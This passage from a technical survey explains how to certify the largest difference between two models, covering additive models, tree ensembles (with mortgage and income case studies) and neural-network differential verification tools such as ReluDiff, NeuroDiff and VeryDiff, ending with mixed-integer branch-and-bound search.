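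If C is not a box, maximising over the smallest box that contains it gives a certified, possibly loose, upper bound. Linear models can handle any convex region, because maximising a linear function over one is a standard problem. For functions known only to be smooth within each piece, Wei and colleagues bound how far a search of a given length can fall short of the maximum.

The splitting also fails when a model has terms that depend on several features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two terms share a feature x₂ that is either 0 or 1. The first term is −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, and the second is 3 when x₂ = 0 and −2 when x₂ = 1, so their sum is always 1. Minimising each term separately gives −4, because it sets x₂ to 0 in one term and to 1 in the other. This is a valid lower bound on the sum, but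 it is far below the true minimum of 1.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that even terms with a small, fixed number of features make it much harder to find the fewest features whose values guarantee a prediction. This problem is related to computing a maximum deviation, but their result doesn't show how hard that computation is. They get exact answers when the terms share few features, so a model with a handful of interactions may still be manageable.

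Even without interactions, a single curve can be hard to maximise. In a *neural additive model*, each curve is a small neural network with one input. People usually read such a model by plotting the curves at sampled points, but *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In one example, judging by the samples, only the first feature can lower the score, but the second feature's curve dips far enough between samples to reverse the decision.

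To solve this, they find each curve's minimum value by binary search. A verification program decides whether the curve stays above the midpoint of the interval known to contain the minimum, which halves the interval. Ten steps shrink it about a thousandfold, and the searches for different curves can run at the same time. If each of 20 minima is known to within 0.001, their sum is known to within 0.02, so the bounds on an additive model remain useful even when its curves have no simple formula.

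### Mortgage approvals and incomes

Wei and colleagues tested these calculations on mortgage and income data. They measured deviation as the absolute difference between predicted probabilities. They scaled each continuous feature to a standard deviation of 1, then defined the region as a union of balls around the test data.

The mortgage data came from applications that US lenders recorded in 2018. The researchers kept conventional first mortgages for single-family main homes, removed demographic columns, and drew a 10% sample. Lenders had approved nearly 93% of these applications, so the researchers gave approvals and denials equal total weight in training. The reference was an eight-leaf decision tree that split first on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials, was 70.9%. They compared it with an Explainable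 Boosting Machine, an additive model whose curves are step functions. Balanced accuracy for this type of model levelled off at about 72%, and the model they examined, with up to 32 steps per continuous feature, came close to that.

The model's predicted probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was above 52%. The tree gives these applicants a low probability, but the model gave some of them a much higher one, mainly because they had requested a preapproval, which raises its score considerably. Other features added to the difference as the balls grew. For example, the loan was 74% of the property's value in the worst case in the test set itself, but below 33% at larger radii, which makes an application look safer. An expert might prefer the tree's prediction here and conclude that a preapproval request shouldn't outweigh heavy debts.

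The largest difference in the other direction was in a leaf where the tree predicts 0.652 for everyone. Even at a radius of 0.1, the worst case was an applicant with an income of at most $28,500 and a loan slightly larger than the value of the property, which was $120,000. At a radius of 0.4, the debt-to-income ratio also reached the leaf's limit of 52%. All four values are reasons to refuse a mortgage, and the model lowers its prediction for such applicants, while the tree gives them the same prediction as stronger applicants in the leaf. An expert might prefer the model in this case. The researchers suggested both judgments themselves, as no loan officer took part in the study.

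The income data, a standard dataset called Adult Income, revealed a likely fault in the model. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The reference was again a tree with eight leaves, this time with an accuracy of 85.0%, and the model was an Explainable Boosting Machine with up to eight steps per continuous feature and an accuracy of 86.2%. In one leaf, for married people with high education and high capital gains, the tree gives a probability of 0.996. Wei and colleagues looked for the inputs in this leaf to which the model gives the lowest probability:

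| Radius of the balls | Capital loss in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 (test data only) | $0 |
| 0.1 | $0 to $40 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | $0 to $78 |
| 0.8 and above | $1,598 to $1,759 |

The model's curve for capital losses dips between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so a lower score there makes little sense, and the researchers suspect the dip is an artifact of training. Looking only at the test applicant with the largest deviation would not have revealed it. Someone reading the plotted curves could have noticed it, but the calculation also showed that the dip contributed more than any other feature to the deviation in that leaf.

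For both additive models and logistic regression, the maximum deviation was larger with balls of positive radius than on the test data alone. It jumped at radius 1, when categories can begin to change. On the mortgage data, this jump took the additive model's deviation to its maximum over the entire input space. Some of the worst cases at large radii are unrealistic. In the income study, the six most influential features didn't form an impossible combination, but some of the less influential ones did, such as being both female and a husband.

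More complex models did not always have larger deviations. Allowing the Explainable Boosting Machine more steps barely changed its deviation, because finer steps do not make a curve much higher or lower. Logistic regression's deviation depended much more on the size of its coefficients, because its straight lines never level off and extreme inputs produce extreme scores. On a third dataset, of Lending Club loans, one of its worst cases had a debt-to-income ratio of 505% in the test data and 999% over the whole input space. The Explainable Boosting Machine's curves flatten out, and its deviations on that dataset were much smaller. A developer who expects unusual inputs therefore has reason to prefer curves that level off, even if accuracy on the test data is the same.

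These results are exact for the tree or additive model itself. If that model only approximates a more complex one, a bound for the complex model must also account for the difference between the two.

### Forests and boosted trees

A *random forest* averages the outputs of many trees, and a *boosted ensemble* adds them. Each tree still divides the space into boxes, but the ensemble's output depends on which combination of leaves an input reaches, one in each tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

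Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turned the search for possible combinations of leaves into a graph problem. Each leaf is a node, and two nodes are joined if their boxes overlap. A *clique* is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Intervals on a line that all overlap in pairs share a common point, and the same is true of boxes because it holds for each feature separately. A clique with one leaf from every tree therefore corresponds to a real box of inputs, on which the ensemble has a single output. There are at most roughly (2m)^d of these boxes for m leaves and d features. With 80 leaves and two features this is 25,600, so listing every clique is feasible for a large ensemble with very few features.

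Wei and colleagues add the leaves of the reference tree to the graph, so each complete clique also fixes the reference's output and gives one value of the deviation. They search the graph with a method adapted from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). The method builds each clique one leaf at a time, starting with the smallest tree, which is usually the reference. Once a clique is complete, any input in its box is a witness to that deviation.

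For an incomplete clique, the search computes an upper bound by choosing the worst compatible leaf in each remaining tree. Suppose the reference leaf gives 0.2 and the leaf chosen from the first of three trees adds 0.3. If the compatible leaves of the second tree add between 0 and 0.2, and those of the third between −0.1 and 0.1, the model's total lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so it deviates from the reference by at most 0.4. The true maximum may be lower, because the worst leaves of the second and third trees may not overlap. If the search has already found a witness with a deviation of 0.45, it can skip this branch.

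At any point in the search, the best witness gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation, and the largest bound among the unexplored branches (or the best witness, if that is larger) gives an upper bound. The two bounds meet when the search finishes. Wei and colleagues stopped each search after two hours, and for random forests they often had to rely on the bounds reached by then. On the income data, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest. They suggest that averaging more trees makes the model smoother. The maximum itself may not have fallen, since it could lie anywhere below the upper bound, and witnesses became harder to find as the forests grew. On the Lending Club data, the upper bound stayed around 0.7, which is too high to reassure a lender.

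No method is likely to be fast for every ensemble. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) relies on a known construction that turns a logical formula into an ensemble that outputs "false" for every input unless some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an ensemble ever differs from the constant "false" is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

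### Comparing ensembles since 2022

Emine and colleagues nevertheless compare ensembles with up to 1,000 trees. They aim to remove trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest without changing any decision. After each attempt, an exact solver takes each pair of classes y and c and searches the inputs that the original ensemble assigns to y for the one where the smaller ensemble's score for c exceeds its score for y by the most. If this difference is not positive for any pair, the two ensembles always choose the same class. Otherwise the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the program takes it into account in the next attempt.

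The solver uses variables for the path through each tree and constraints that keep the paths consistent, so that no feature counts as both below 5 and above 6. It works on two weightings of the same trees. Two unrelated ensembles also fit this form if we pool their trees and give each model a weight of zero on the other's trees. Changing the objective to the difference between the two scores would give the maximum deviation, although Emine and colleagues did not test this.

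Their running times depended heavily on the data and on the depth of the trees. For ensembles of 1,000 trees with one split each, the whole procedure took about 10 minutes and 16 solver calls on criminal-justice data, but seven and a half hours and 172 calls on housing data. For 50 gradient-boosted trees on the housing data, it took 86 seconds when each tree had one split and more than two hours when the trees had depth three.

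How the trees were trained also affects verification time, at least for checks of robustness around single inputs. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, which fits the usual use of many shallow trees in boosting.

Other recent work measures how widespread a disagreement is as well as whether it exists. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble with itself on two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as race or age. The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the output is constant within each cell. The paper's tool, XCount, estimates how many cells have a counterpart that differs only in the chosen features but whose output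 differs by more than a set gap. In a small example with two trees, two of the nine cells do. At the settings used in the paper, the estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% confidence.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But XCount counts a narrow cell the same as a wide one, so 1% of the cells may contain far more or far less than 1% of the applicants. Like a statistical bound, the count also puts no limit on the size of the difference.

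XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each, while the next best tool solved 721. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees, with depths of three to six. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems in which the ensemble had more than 400 distinct thresholds, and the largest ensembles had over 4,000.

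## Bounding the difference between two neural networks layer by layer

A ReLU network has too many linear pieces for a program to list them all, as it can with the leaves of a tree, so the practical aim for most pairs of networks is a certified upper bound on their difference. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds often gives a result too loose to be useful, even when the networks are almost identical. *Differential verification* instead bounds the difference directly, starting from zero at the inputs and updating the bound at every layer.

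### Why separate bounds fail

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the problem using two simple functions, f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f₀(x) = ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1. Both are zero when x is negative, and they differ by 0.1x when x is positive, so the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

Taken separately, f ranges from 0 to 2.1 and f₀ from 0 to 2. Subtracting these ranges gives the interval [−2, 2.1], whose endpoints pair the lowest value of f with the highest value of f₀, and the reverse. Neither extreme can occur, because both functions receive the same x.

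Following the difference works much better. Before ReLU, the two values are 2.1x and 2x, which differ by 0.1x, so by at most 0.1 in either direction. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference afterwards still lies in [−0.1, 0.1], about a twentieth of the width. Splitting the region at zero removes the remaining error. For negative x both outputs are zero, for positive x the difference is exactly 0.1x, and together the two halves give [0, 0.1]. (The algorithm printed in the ReluDiff paper gives an upper bound of about 2 before splitting, because the researchers had not yet proved the tighter rule when they submitted it. A footnote states that rule.)

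Single-network tools can keep some of the connection between the two functions by using *symbolic intervals*, whose ends are formulas in the inputs instead of numbers. Without ReLU, the formulas 2.1x and 2x subtract to 0.1x and nothing is lost. But ReLU(2x) is not a linear formula on the whole region, so ReluVal, a single-network verifier, replaces it with the numbers 0 and 2, and the connection to x disappears. In a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, Paulsen and colleagues rounded every weight to a whole number and bounded the change in the output:

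| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Separate numerical intervals | −25.76 to 22.93 |
| Separate symbolic intervals | −21.36 to 19.13 |
| ReluDiff, one pass | −0.53 to 6.81 |

The same loss explains why ReluVal and DeepPoly could not show that a network equals its own copy. Joining the copies into one network makes them share an input, but both tools still add a separate error to each copy at every unstable neuron. Neither tool tracks that the two errors are equal, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. In a method that tracks the difference between the copies, the difference starts at zero and stays there through every layer because the weights are identical, so a single pass proves the copies equal.

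### The method step by step

The new network and the reference network must have the same number of layers, and the tool pairs their neurons by position. If one network has fewer neurons in a layer, the user can fill the gap with neurons whose weights are all zero. For each pair, the tool keeps bounds on the value in the new network, the value in the reference network, and the difference between them.

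**The affine step** handles the weighted sums. Let y₁ and y₂ be the values that the previous layer produces in the two networks, and let Δ = y₁ − y₂. Network 1 computes W₁y₁ + b₁, where W₁ holds its weights and b₁ its added constants (the *biases*), and network 2 computes W₂y₂ + b₂. Subtracting these, and adding and subtracting W₁y₂, gives

> new difference = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The term W₁Δ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference this layer introduces. The equation is exact, but the bounds a tool puts into it may be loose.

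Suppose the original and rounded networks have the same inputs to a layer, with x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5. Before ReLU, one neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original network and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the rounded one. The rounded value minus the original is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Bounding the two values separately gives [−2, 10] for the rounded neuron and [−2.9, 9.3] for the original, and subtracting these ranges gives a much wider bound of [−11.3, 12.9]. The other neuron in the layer changes from 1.1x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂, so its difference is −0.1x₁, which lies between −0.6 and −0.4.

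**The ReLU step** depends on the sign of each sum. A neuron is *active* if its sum is positive throughout the region and *inactive* if its sum is negative throughout. Otherwise it is unstable. With three states for each neuron there are nine combinations, which reduce to six if we ignore which network is which. Here d is the difference before ReLU:

| States of the two neurons | Difference after ReLU |
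|---|---|
| Both inactive | 0 |
| Both active | d |
| One active, one inactive | The active neuron's value (negative if it is in network 2) |
| One unstable, one inactive | The unstable neuron's output (negative if it is in network 2) |
| One unstable, one active | Somewhere between 0 and d |
| Both unstable | Somewhere between 0 and d |

In the last two rows, tracking the difference introduces an error of its own. To see how a tool limits this error, suppose the neuron in network 2 is active, with a sum n between 1 and 3, and the difference d before ReLU is between −2 and 0.5. The sum in network 1 is n + d, which may be negative. The difference after ReLU is −n if that sum is negative, because network 1 then outputs zero, and d otherwise. Both cases fit the formula max(−n, d), which gives the interval [−2, 0.5]. Subtracting the separate output intervals would give [−3, 2.5].

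In the rounded network, the first pair of neurons is unstable in both networks and its difference is positive, so after ReLU the difference lies between 0 and 1.1. The second pair is active in both, so its difference stays between −0.6 and −0.4. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and −1 in network 1, and 0.9 and −1.2 in network 2. The differences from the previous layer contribute between 0.4 and 1.7 to the difference at this neuron. The weight changes, multiplied by network 2's values (at most 9.3 and 11.6), contribute between 1.08 and 3.25. The difference at this neuron is therefore within [1.48, 4.95], and most of it comes from the changed weights.

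If the bound on every output difference is within the tolerance, ReluDiff has proved ε-equivalence on the region. Otherwise, it runs both networks on a sample of inputs, looking for one where the outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it finds none, it splits the range of one input variable in half and analyses each half separately. Fewer neurons are unstable on a smaller region, so the bounds are tighter. The largest bound over all the pieces holds for the whole region.

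The choice of input to cut matters a great deal. In an example by Paulsen and colleagues, ReluVal would cut x₁ because it has the larger influence on a network's output. But the two networks' slopes with respect to x₁ differ by only 0.1, while their slopes with respect to x₂ may differ by as much as 1. ReluDiff multiplies the difference in slopes by the width of the input's range, so it cuts x₂.

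Better bounds also mean the region needs to be split fewer times. On one collision-avoidance property, ReluVal had to check more than 66 million pieces, while ReluDiff had to check about 66,000.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff keeps a formula for the difference while the neurons are stable, but at an unstable pair it usually replaces the formula with constant bounds. In the example with ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x), it records that the difference is between −0.1 and 0.1 but loses the information that the difference tends to rise with x.

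*NeuroDiff* keeps part of the formula by using *convex approximations*, which here are sloping bounds. If d lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then the difference after ReLU is

> at most u(d − l)/(u − l) and at least −l(d − u)/(u − l).

The upper bound rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, and the lower bound rises from l to 0 over the same range. In the example, d = 0.1x, so the difference lies between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. The extremes of these bounds over the whole region are still −0.1 and 0.1, but at any given x the gap between the bounds is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

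The formula makes the bounds tighter in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds −0.05x from another neuron. With flat bounds, the total could be anywhere in [−0.15, 0.15]. With sloping bounds, the terms in x cancel and leave [−0.05, 0.05].

NeuroDiff also represents some of the uncertain differences with symbolic variables. Suppose z is a difference between −0.1 and 0.1, and a later layer adds z from one path to −0.9z from another. A tool that tracks only ranges must allow for anything from −0.19 to 0.19, while one that keeps z as a variable can simplify the sum to 0.1z, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Variables add computation, and in NeuroDiff a new variable in a later layer eliminates the earlier ones. NeuroDiff therefore introduces them for only a limited number of unstable neurons, starting with the earliest layers, where errors have the most remaining layers in which to grow.

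For another small network with rounded weights, subtracting separate symbolic bounds gave a difference interval of [−21.83, 21.12], and ReluDiff gave [−3.11, 2.56]. Sloping bounds tightened the interval to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding a named difference tightened it further to [−1.65, 1.18].

VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, tracks every such error separately by using *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along a fixed list of directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes it as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each amount. The first few amounts represent the inputs, and an unstable neuron usually adds one more to represent the error made there. Weighted sums of zonotopes can be computed exactly, so each error can still be tracked separately through all later affine steps.

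For ReLU(2x), the zonotope is x + 0.5 + 0.5e₁, where e₁ can be anything between −1 and 1. This contains every true value, but also some negative ones that ReLU can't produce. For ReLU(2.1x), it is 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525e₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives a range from −1.05 to 1.1. The terms in x nearly cancel, but e₁ and e₂ vary independently, so their errors add up. Even if the two functions were identical, 0.5e₂ − 0.5e₁ would remain, and the bound would be [−1, 1].

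VeryDiff avoids this by using a third zonotope for the difference, which it updates alongside the two networks' zonotopes. In the example, the third zonotope is 0.05x + 0.05e₃. At each x, this gives the same range as NeuroDiff's sloping bounds, but the leftover error now has its own variable, e₃, which the analysis can use in later layers.

### How much the tools prove

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and recognising a person's activity from phone sensors. They compared each network with a copy whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. With a limit of 30 minutes per property, ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties, ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly proved 322.

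ReluDiff's advantage was largest when the region was wide enough to make many neurons unstable. When only three pixels of a digit could vary, ReluVal proved 297 of 300 properties and ReluDiff all 300. When every pixel could vary by three grey levels out of 255, ReluVal proved 47 of 300 and ReluDiff 222. All 78 of ReluDiff's failures on these wider regions were on the largest digit network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons. The other tools proved none of these properties for that network. ReluDiff's remaining 19 failures were on collision-avoidance networks.

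Reducing weights to 16-bit precision changes them very little, so these tests suit a method that relies on similar weights. Teuber and colleagues left the 16-bit networks out of their own evaluation because rounding errors might invalidate the proofs.

*NeuroDiff* reports tests on the same networks with stricter tolerances and wider regions. It compares its method with a version of ReluDiff that has better bounds on the individual networks. On one collision-avoidance property with a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff succeeded for 41 of 45 networks and the improved ReluDiff for 15. On the largest digit network, with 24 randomly chosen pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

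The two improvements in NeuroDiff tighten the bound much more together than separately. When every pixel could vary by up to eight grey levels, a single pass of the improved ReluDiff gave an average bound of 3.80. Adding named differences alone reduced this to 3.77, adding sloping bounds alone reduced it to 2.39, and adding both reduced it to 1.30.

VeryDiff's tests used pruned networks, whose weights change more. Teuber and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN, the fastest general verifier in the field's 2024 competition, which analysed each pair of networks as one joined network. They also ran VeryDiff without its difference zonotope, subtracting the zonotopes of the two networks instead. This gives the number of proofs for each:

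| Networks and property | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without difference tracking | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, ε-equivalence | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Digits, ε-equivalence | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Particle jets, δ-Top-1 equivalence | 77 | 73 | 18 |

The time limit was two minutes per comparison for collision avoidance and digits, and ten minutes for particle jets. Many of the pairs differ by more than the property allows, which limits how many proofs are possible. Of the 1,600 particle-jet comparisons, 1,427 had counterexamples, so there were at most 173 proofs to find.

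The middle column shows that tracking the difference raised the number of proofs on digits from 23 to 352. It hardly mattered for collision avoidance, where VeryDiff would have beaten α,β-CROWN without it. The number of inputs probably explains this. Collision-avoidance networks have five, so cutting the region into small pieces soon makes most neurons stable. A digit has 784 pixels, and cutting them one at a time makes little progress, so the bounds have to be good from the start. On the particle-jet networks, which have 16 inputs, the main gain was in speed.

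Part of VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN may also come from the test setup, because Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor thread and had to adapt α,β-CROWN's recommended settings. On the digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because α,β-CROWN begins with an attack, a direct search for inputs that violate the property. VeryDiff has no such search, so someone who suspects two networks differ would do better to run an attack first.

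VeryDiff also did better than NeuroDiff on the single-output version of ε-equivalence that NeuroDiff's code checks. It proved 169 collision-avoidance properties to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit properties to NeuroDiff's 410.

### Why the chosen class is harder to compare

Tracking the difference does not help prove Top-1 equivalence. On digit networks that Teuber and colleagues had pruned and retrained, VeryDiff proved 1,401 cases and found 131 counterexamples with the difference zonotope, compared with 1,433 and 152 without it. The extra calculations took time that the tool could have spent splitting the region into smaller pieces.

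A tight bound on the difference between the networks does not generally prove top-1 equivalence. Consider the lead of the reference's top class over some other class, which is the first class's score minus the second's. Suppose the tool has proved that the new network's lead differs from the reference's by at most 0.2. Top-1 equivalence covers every input where the reference's lead is zero or more, so the bound guarantees only that the new network's lead is at least −0.2. A negative lead means the new network chooses a different class, so equivalence remains unproven. A bound of 0.1 or 0.01 has the same problem. The bound would be enough only if the new network never reduced the reference's lead, which is unlikely for any real pair.

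δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.9 only covers inputs where the reference's lead is at least 2.2, which leaves room for the difference between the networks. With the same bound of 0.2, the new network's lead is at least 2.0, which completes the proof. This argument doesn't depend on zonotopes, so Teuber and colleagues conclude that the limitation applies to differential verification in general.

VeryDiff solves a linear optimisation problem for each pair of classes, A and B. Among the outputs that the three zonotopes allow, it considers those where the reference puts A ahead of every other class by the required lead. It then finds the largest amount by which the new network could score B above A. If no pair gives a positive amount, the property holds on that piece of the region.

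The benefit also depends on the threshold. When δ is close to one half, the required lead is close to zero and the problem is nearly Top-1 equivalence again. When δ is very close to 1, so few inputs count that the proof becomes easier without tracking the difference. The three particle-jet cases that only the version without tracking could prove all had δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. At δ = 0.99, tracking made some proofs up to 677 times faster. In one case with δ = 0.9, VeryDiff finished a proof in 300 seconds with tracking. Without tracking, it timed out after ten minutes, having cut the region four times as often and certified only 19% of it. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the benefit peaks between 0.5 and 0.9, a range that would include the thresholds most users want.

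### Why gains shrink as weights diverge

Differential verification stops being worthwhile when the two networks' weights differ too much. The term (W₁ − W₂)y₂ in the affine rule grows with the change in the weights and with the size of the values inside the network. If the weights are unrelated, this term can be as large as those values, and tracking the difference is no better than subtracting separate bounds.

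Two networks can have very different weights while computing the same function. If someone swaps two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the outputs stay the same, but a tool that pairs neurons by position will compare each one with the wrong neuron and find large differences. Putting the neurons back in matching order before the analysis fixes this, but two networks trained separately from random starting weights usually have no exact match.

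Teuber and colleagues measured how much tracking the difference speeds up proofs for networks that use seven measurements to distinguish two varieties of rice. They pruned between 10% and 90% of the neurons and retrained some of the networks. When the absolute changes in the weights added up to less than 20, tracking the difference made the median proof more than 100 times faster, and some proofs more than 1,000 times faster. The speed-ups were smaller when the total change was larger, particularly above 100. Heavier pruning, more training after pruning and pruning in more layers all increase the total change.

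Difference tracking can still help after some retraining. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from several digit-recognition networks and trained them further to recover their accuracy. VeryDiff then proved ε-equivalence in 484 cases with difference tracking and 106 without it.

The advantage was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, on both the rice and the particle-jet networks. Each layer adds an approximation error to the errors it receives, and more layers also mean more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues therefore recommend making a network wider rather than deeper if its equivalence will be verified. Their particle-jet networks had at most four hidden layers, each with at most 80 neurons.

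### Other activations, other comparisons

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends difference tracking beyond pairs of ReLU networks. It covers GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and the polynomials that replace activation functions when a network runs on encrypted data. It also covers convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. The original network and its polynomial version have identical weights, so the term (W₁ − W₂)y₂ is zero, and new differences arise only where a polynomial differs from the function it replaces.

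Here the bounds on individual neurons matter as much as the bound on the difference. A polynomial approximates the original function only within a chosen range and quickly grows without limit outside it, so a single neuron that leaves its range can ruin the output. Designers usually set the ranges from sample data. In one image classifier built this way, slightly rotating the test images and adding noise pushed neurons out of range for 46.7% of the images. Using ranges proved by a verifier prevented this entirely, but the network's accuracy was 75.1% instead of 77.3%.

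Other researchers use the same rules to compare one network's outputs on two slightly different inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, check whether a small change to an input can turn one confident classification into another anywhere in a large region. The input difference can then be as large as the allowed change, instead of zero, while the weights are again identical. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 neurons in one hidden layer or 50 in each of six, while the previous method for this kind of property reached 15 neurons in total. They also checked the core of their soundness proof by computer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the difference between each pair of matching neurons as an extra "relational neuron" and, if the bounds on these differences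 are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

Of these extensions, the one closest to language models concerns transcoders. A transcoder is a wide layer whose features people can interpret, and it stands in for one of the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the largest difference between a block's output and its transcoder's output for inputs in a small neighbourhood. The method bounds the block and the transcoder separately and combines the results, because their internal structures differ and their neurons cannot be paired. The transcoder's single nonlinear layer makes this easier. The result is a separate bound for each block. Bounding the change in the model's final output would still require following these differences through all the later layers, which can enlarge them.

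## Exact search over neural networks and how its cost grows

Following the difference between two networks layer by layer gives a valid bound, but the bound may be well above the true maximum. Given enough time, an exact search finds the maximum deviation and an input that attains it. It writes both networks as one optimisation problem, divides the problem into cases in which the networks are linear, and solves each case or shows that it can't contain the maximum. The number of cases can double with every additional neuron, so running time limits how large the networks and the region can be.

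### Two networks in one problem

The optimisation problem has one set of variables for the input x, shared by both networks, and separate variables for each network's neurons. Every weighted sum becomes a linear equation. The solver maximises f(x) − f₀(x), then f₀(x) − f(x), and the larger result is M. If the networks have several outputs and the measure is the largest difference in any of them, the solver runs twice for each output. Teuber and colleagues call the two networks, joined at their shared input, a *product network*.

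ReLU is the only obstacle, because max(0, z) is not a linear function. A neuron that is active or inactive throughout the region causes no difficulty, since its output y equals z in one case and 0 in the other. For an unstable neuron, whose sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, *mixed-integer programming* offers an exact description. This is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The neuron gets one variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

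> y ≥ 0
>
> y ≥ z
>
> y ≤ u·a
>
> y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

For a neuron with l = −2 and u = 6, the third and fourth constraints are y ≤ 6a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative values of z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then rules out positive values of z. The only solution for z = 4 is therefore a = 1 and y = 4, and the only solution for z = −1 is a = 0 and y = 0. Both values of y match the output of ReLU.

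A solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but inexact. At z = 0 the neuron's output should be 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 1.5. If the only known bounds on z were −20 and 60, the constraints would allow anything up to 15. It therefore helps to compute tight bounds l and u for every neuron before the search begins.

### Branch and bound

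The standard way to search is *branch and bound*. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and compare

> f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 0.6) with f₀(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5).

All three neurons are unstable. The search for the largest value of f − f₀ runs as follows:

1. Relax the problem and solve it. The relaxed maximum is 0.85, at x = 0.5, so 0.85 is a certified upper bound.
2. Run both networks at x = 0.5. Their outputs are 0.5 and 0, so this input is a witness to a difference of 0.5.
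3. Split on the first neuron of f, which gives one case with x ≤ 0 and another with x ≥ 0.
4. Bound each case again. For x ≤ 0 the difference is at most 0.4, less than the witness already shows, so the solver discards the case. For x ≥ 0 the second neuron of f is inactive, and the bound falls to 0.5.

The upper bound now equals the disagreement at the witness, so the search ends. In the other direction, f₀ never exceeds f, so M is 0.5. Three binary variables allow eight combinations, but the solver considered only two cases because fixing one neuron also fixed others and one bound was low enough to rule out its whole branch. In a larger problem, the solver would repeat steps 1 to 4 on every remaining case.

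Stopping the search early still gives usable bounds, as it does for tree ensembles. After step 2, an engineer knows that the largest deviation lies between 0.5 and 0.85. Many verifiers only check whether the deviation can exceed a given threshold. The user then tries several thresholds and takes the lowest one that the verifier proves cannot be exceeded as the certified upper bound.

The solver can split on a neuron, as above, or cut the range of an input in half. Splitting on neurons is a complete method because a network has finitely many neurons, and once each has a fixed sign, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. Cutting an input range can fix the signs of many neurons at once, but the search may then never finish if M exactly equals the threshold.

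### Three approaches to solving it

A general-purpose integer-programming solver, such as the commercial Gurobi, can handle the formulation unchanged. It maximises the difference directly and reports upper and lower bounds on the maximum as it runs. It is slow because it solves linear programs for many cases, and each program includes every neuron of both networks.

α,β-CROWN mostly avoids linear programs. It places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the output to the input, which yields a linear function of x that is never below the true output. Finding the maximum of that function over a box takes almost no time. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit for ReLU, and the α in the name stands for these slopes, which the program adjusts to tighten the final bound. The β stands for extra variables that take account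 of the splits made so far. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that this lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound thousands of cases at the same time. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming, with its own bounds as l and u.

Logic-based solvers grew out of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Marabou 2.0 lets its candidate solution break the ReLU rule at some neurons, adds up the violations, and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out. If it finds that neuron 3 can't be active while neuron 8 is inactive, it skips every later case that contains this pair. Both tools look for an input that violates a property, so a user who wants M has to try a series of thresholds.

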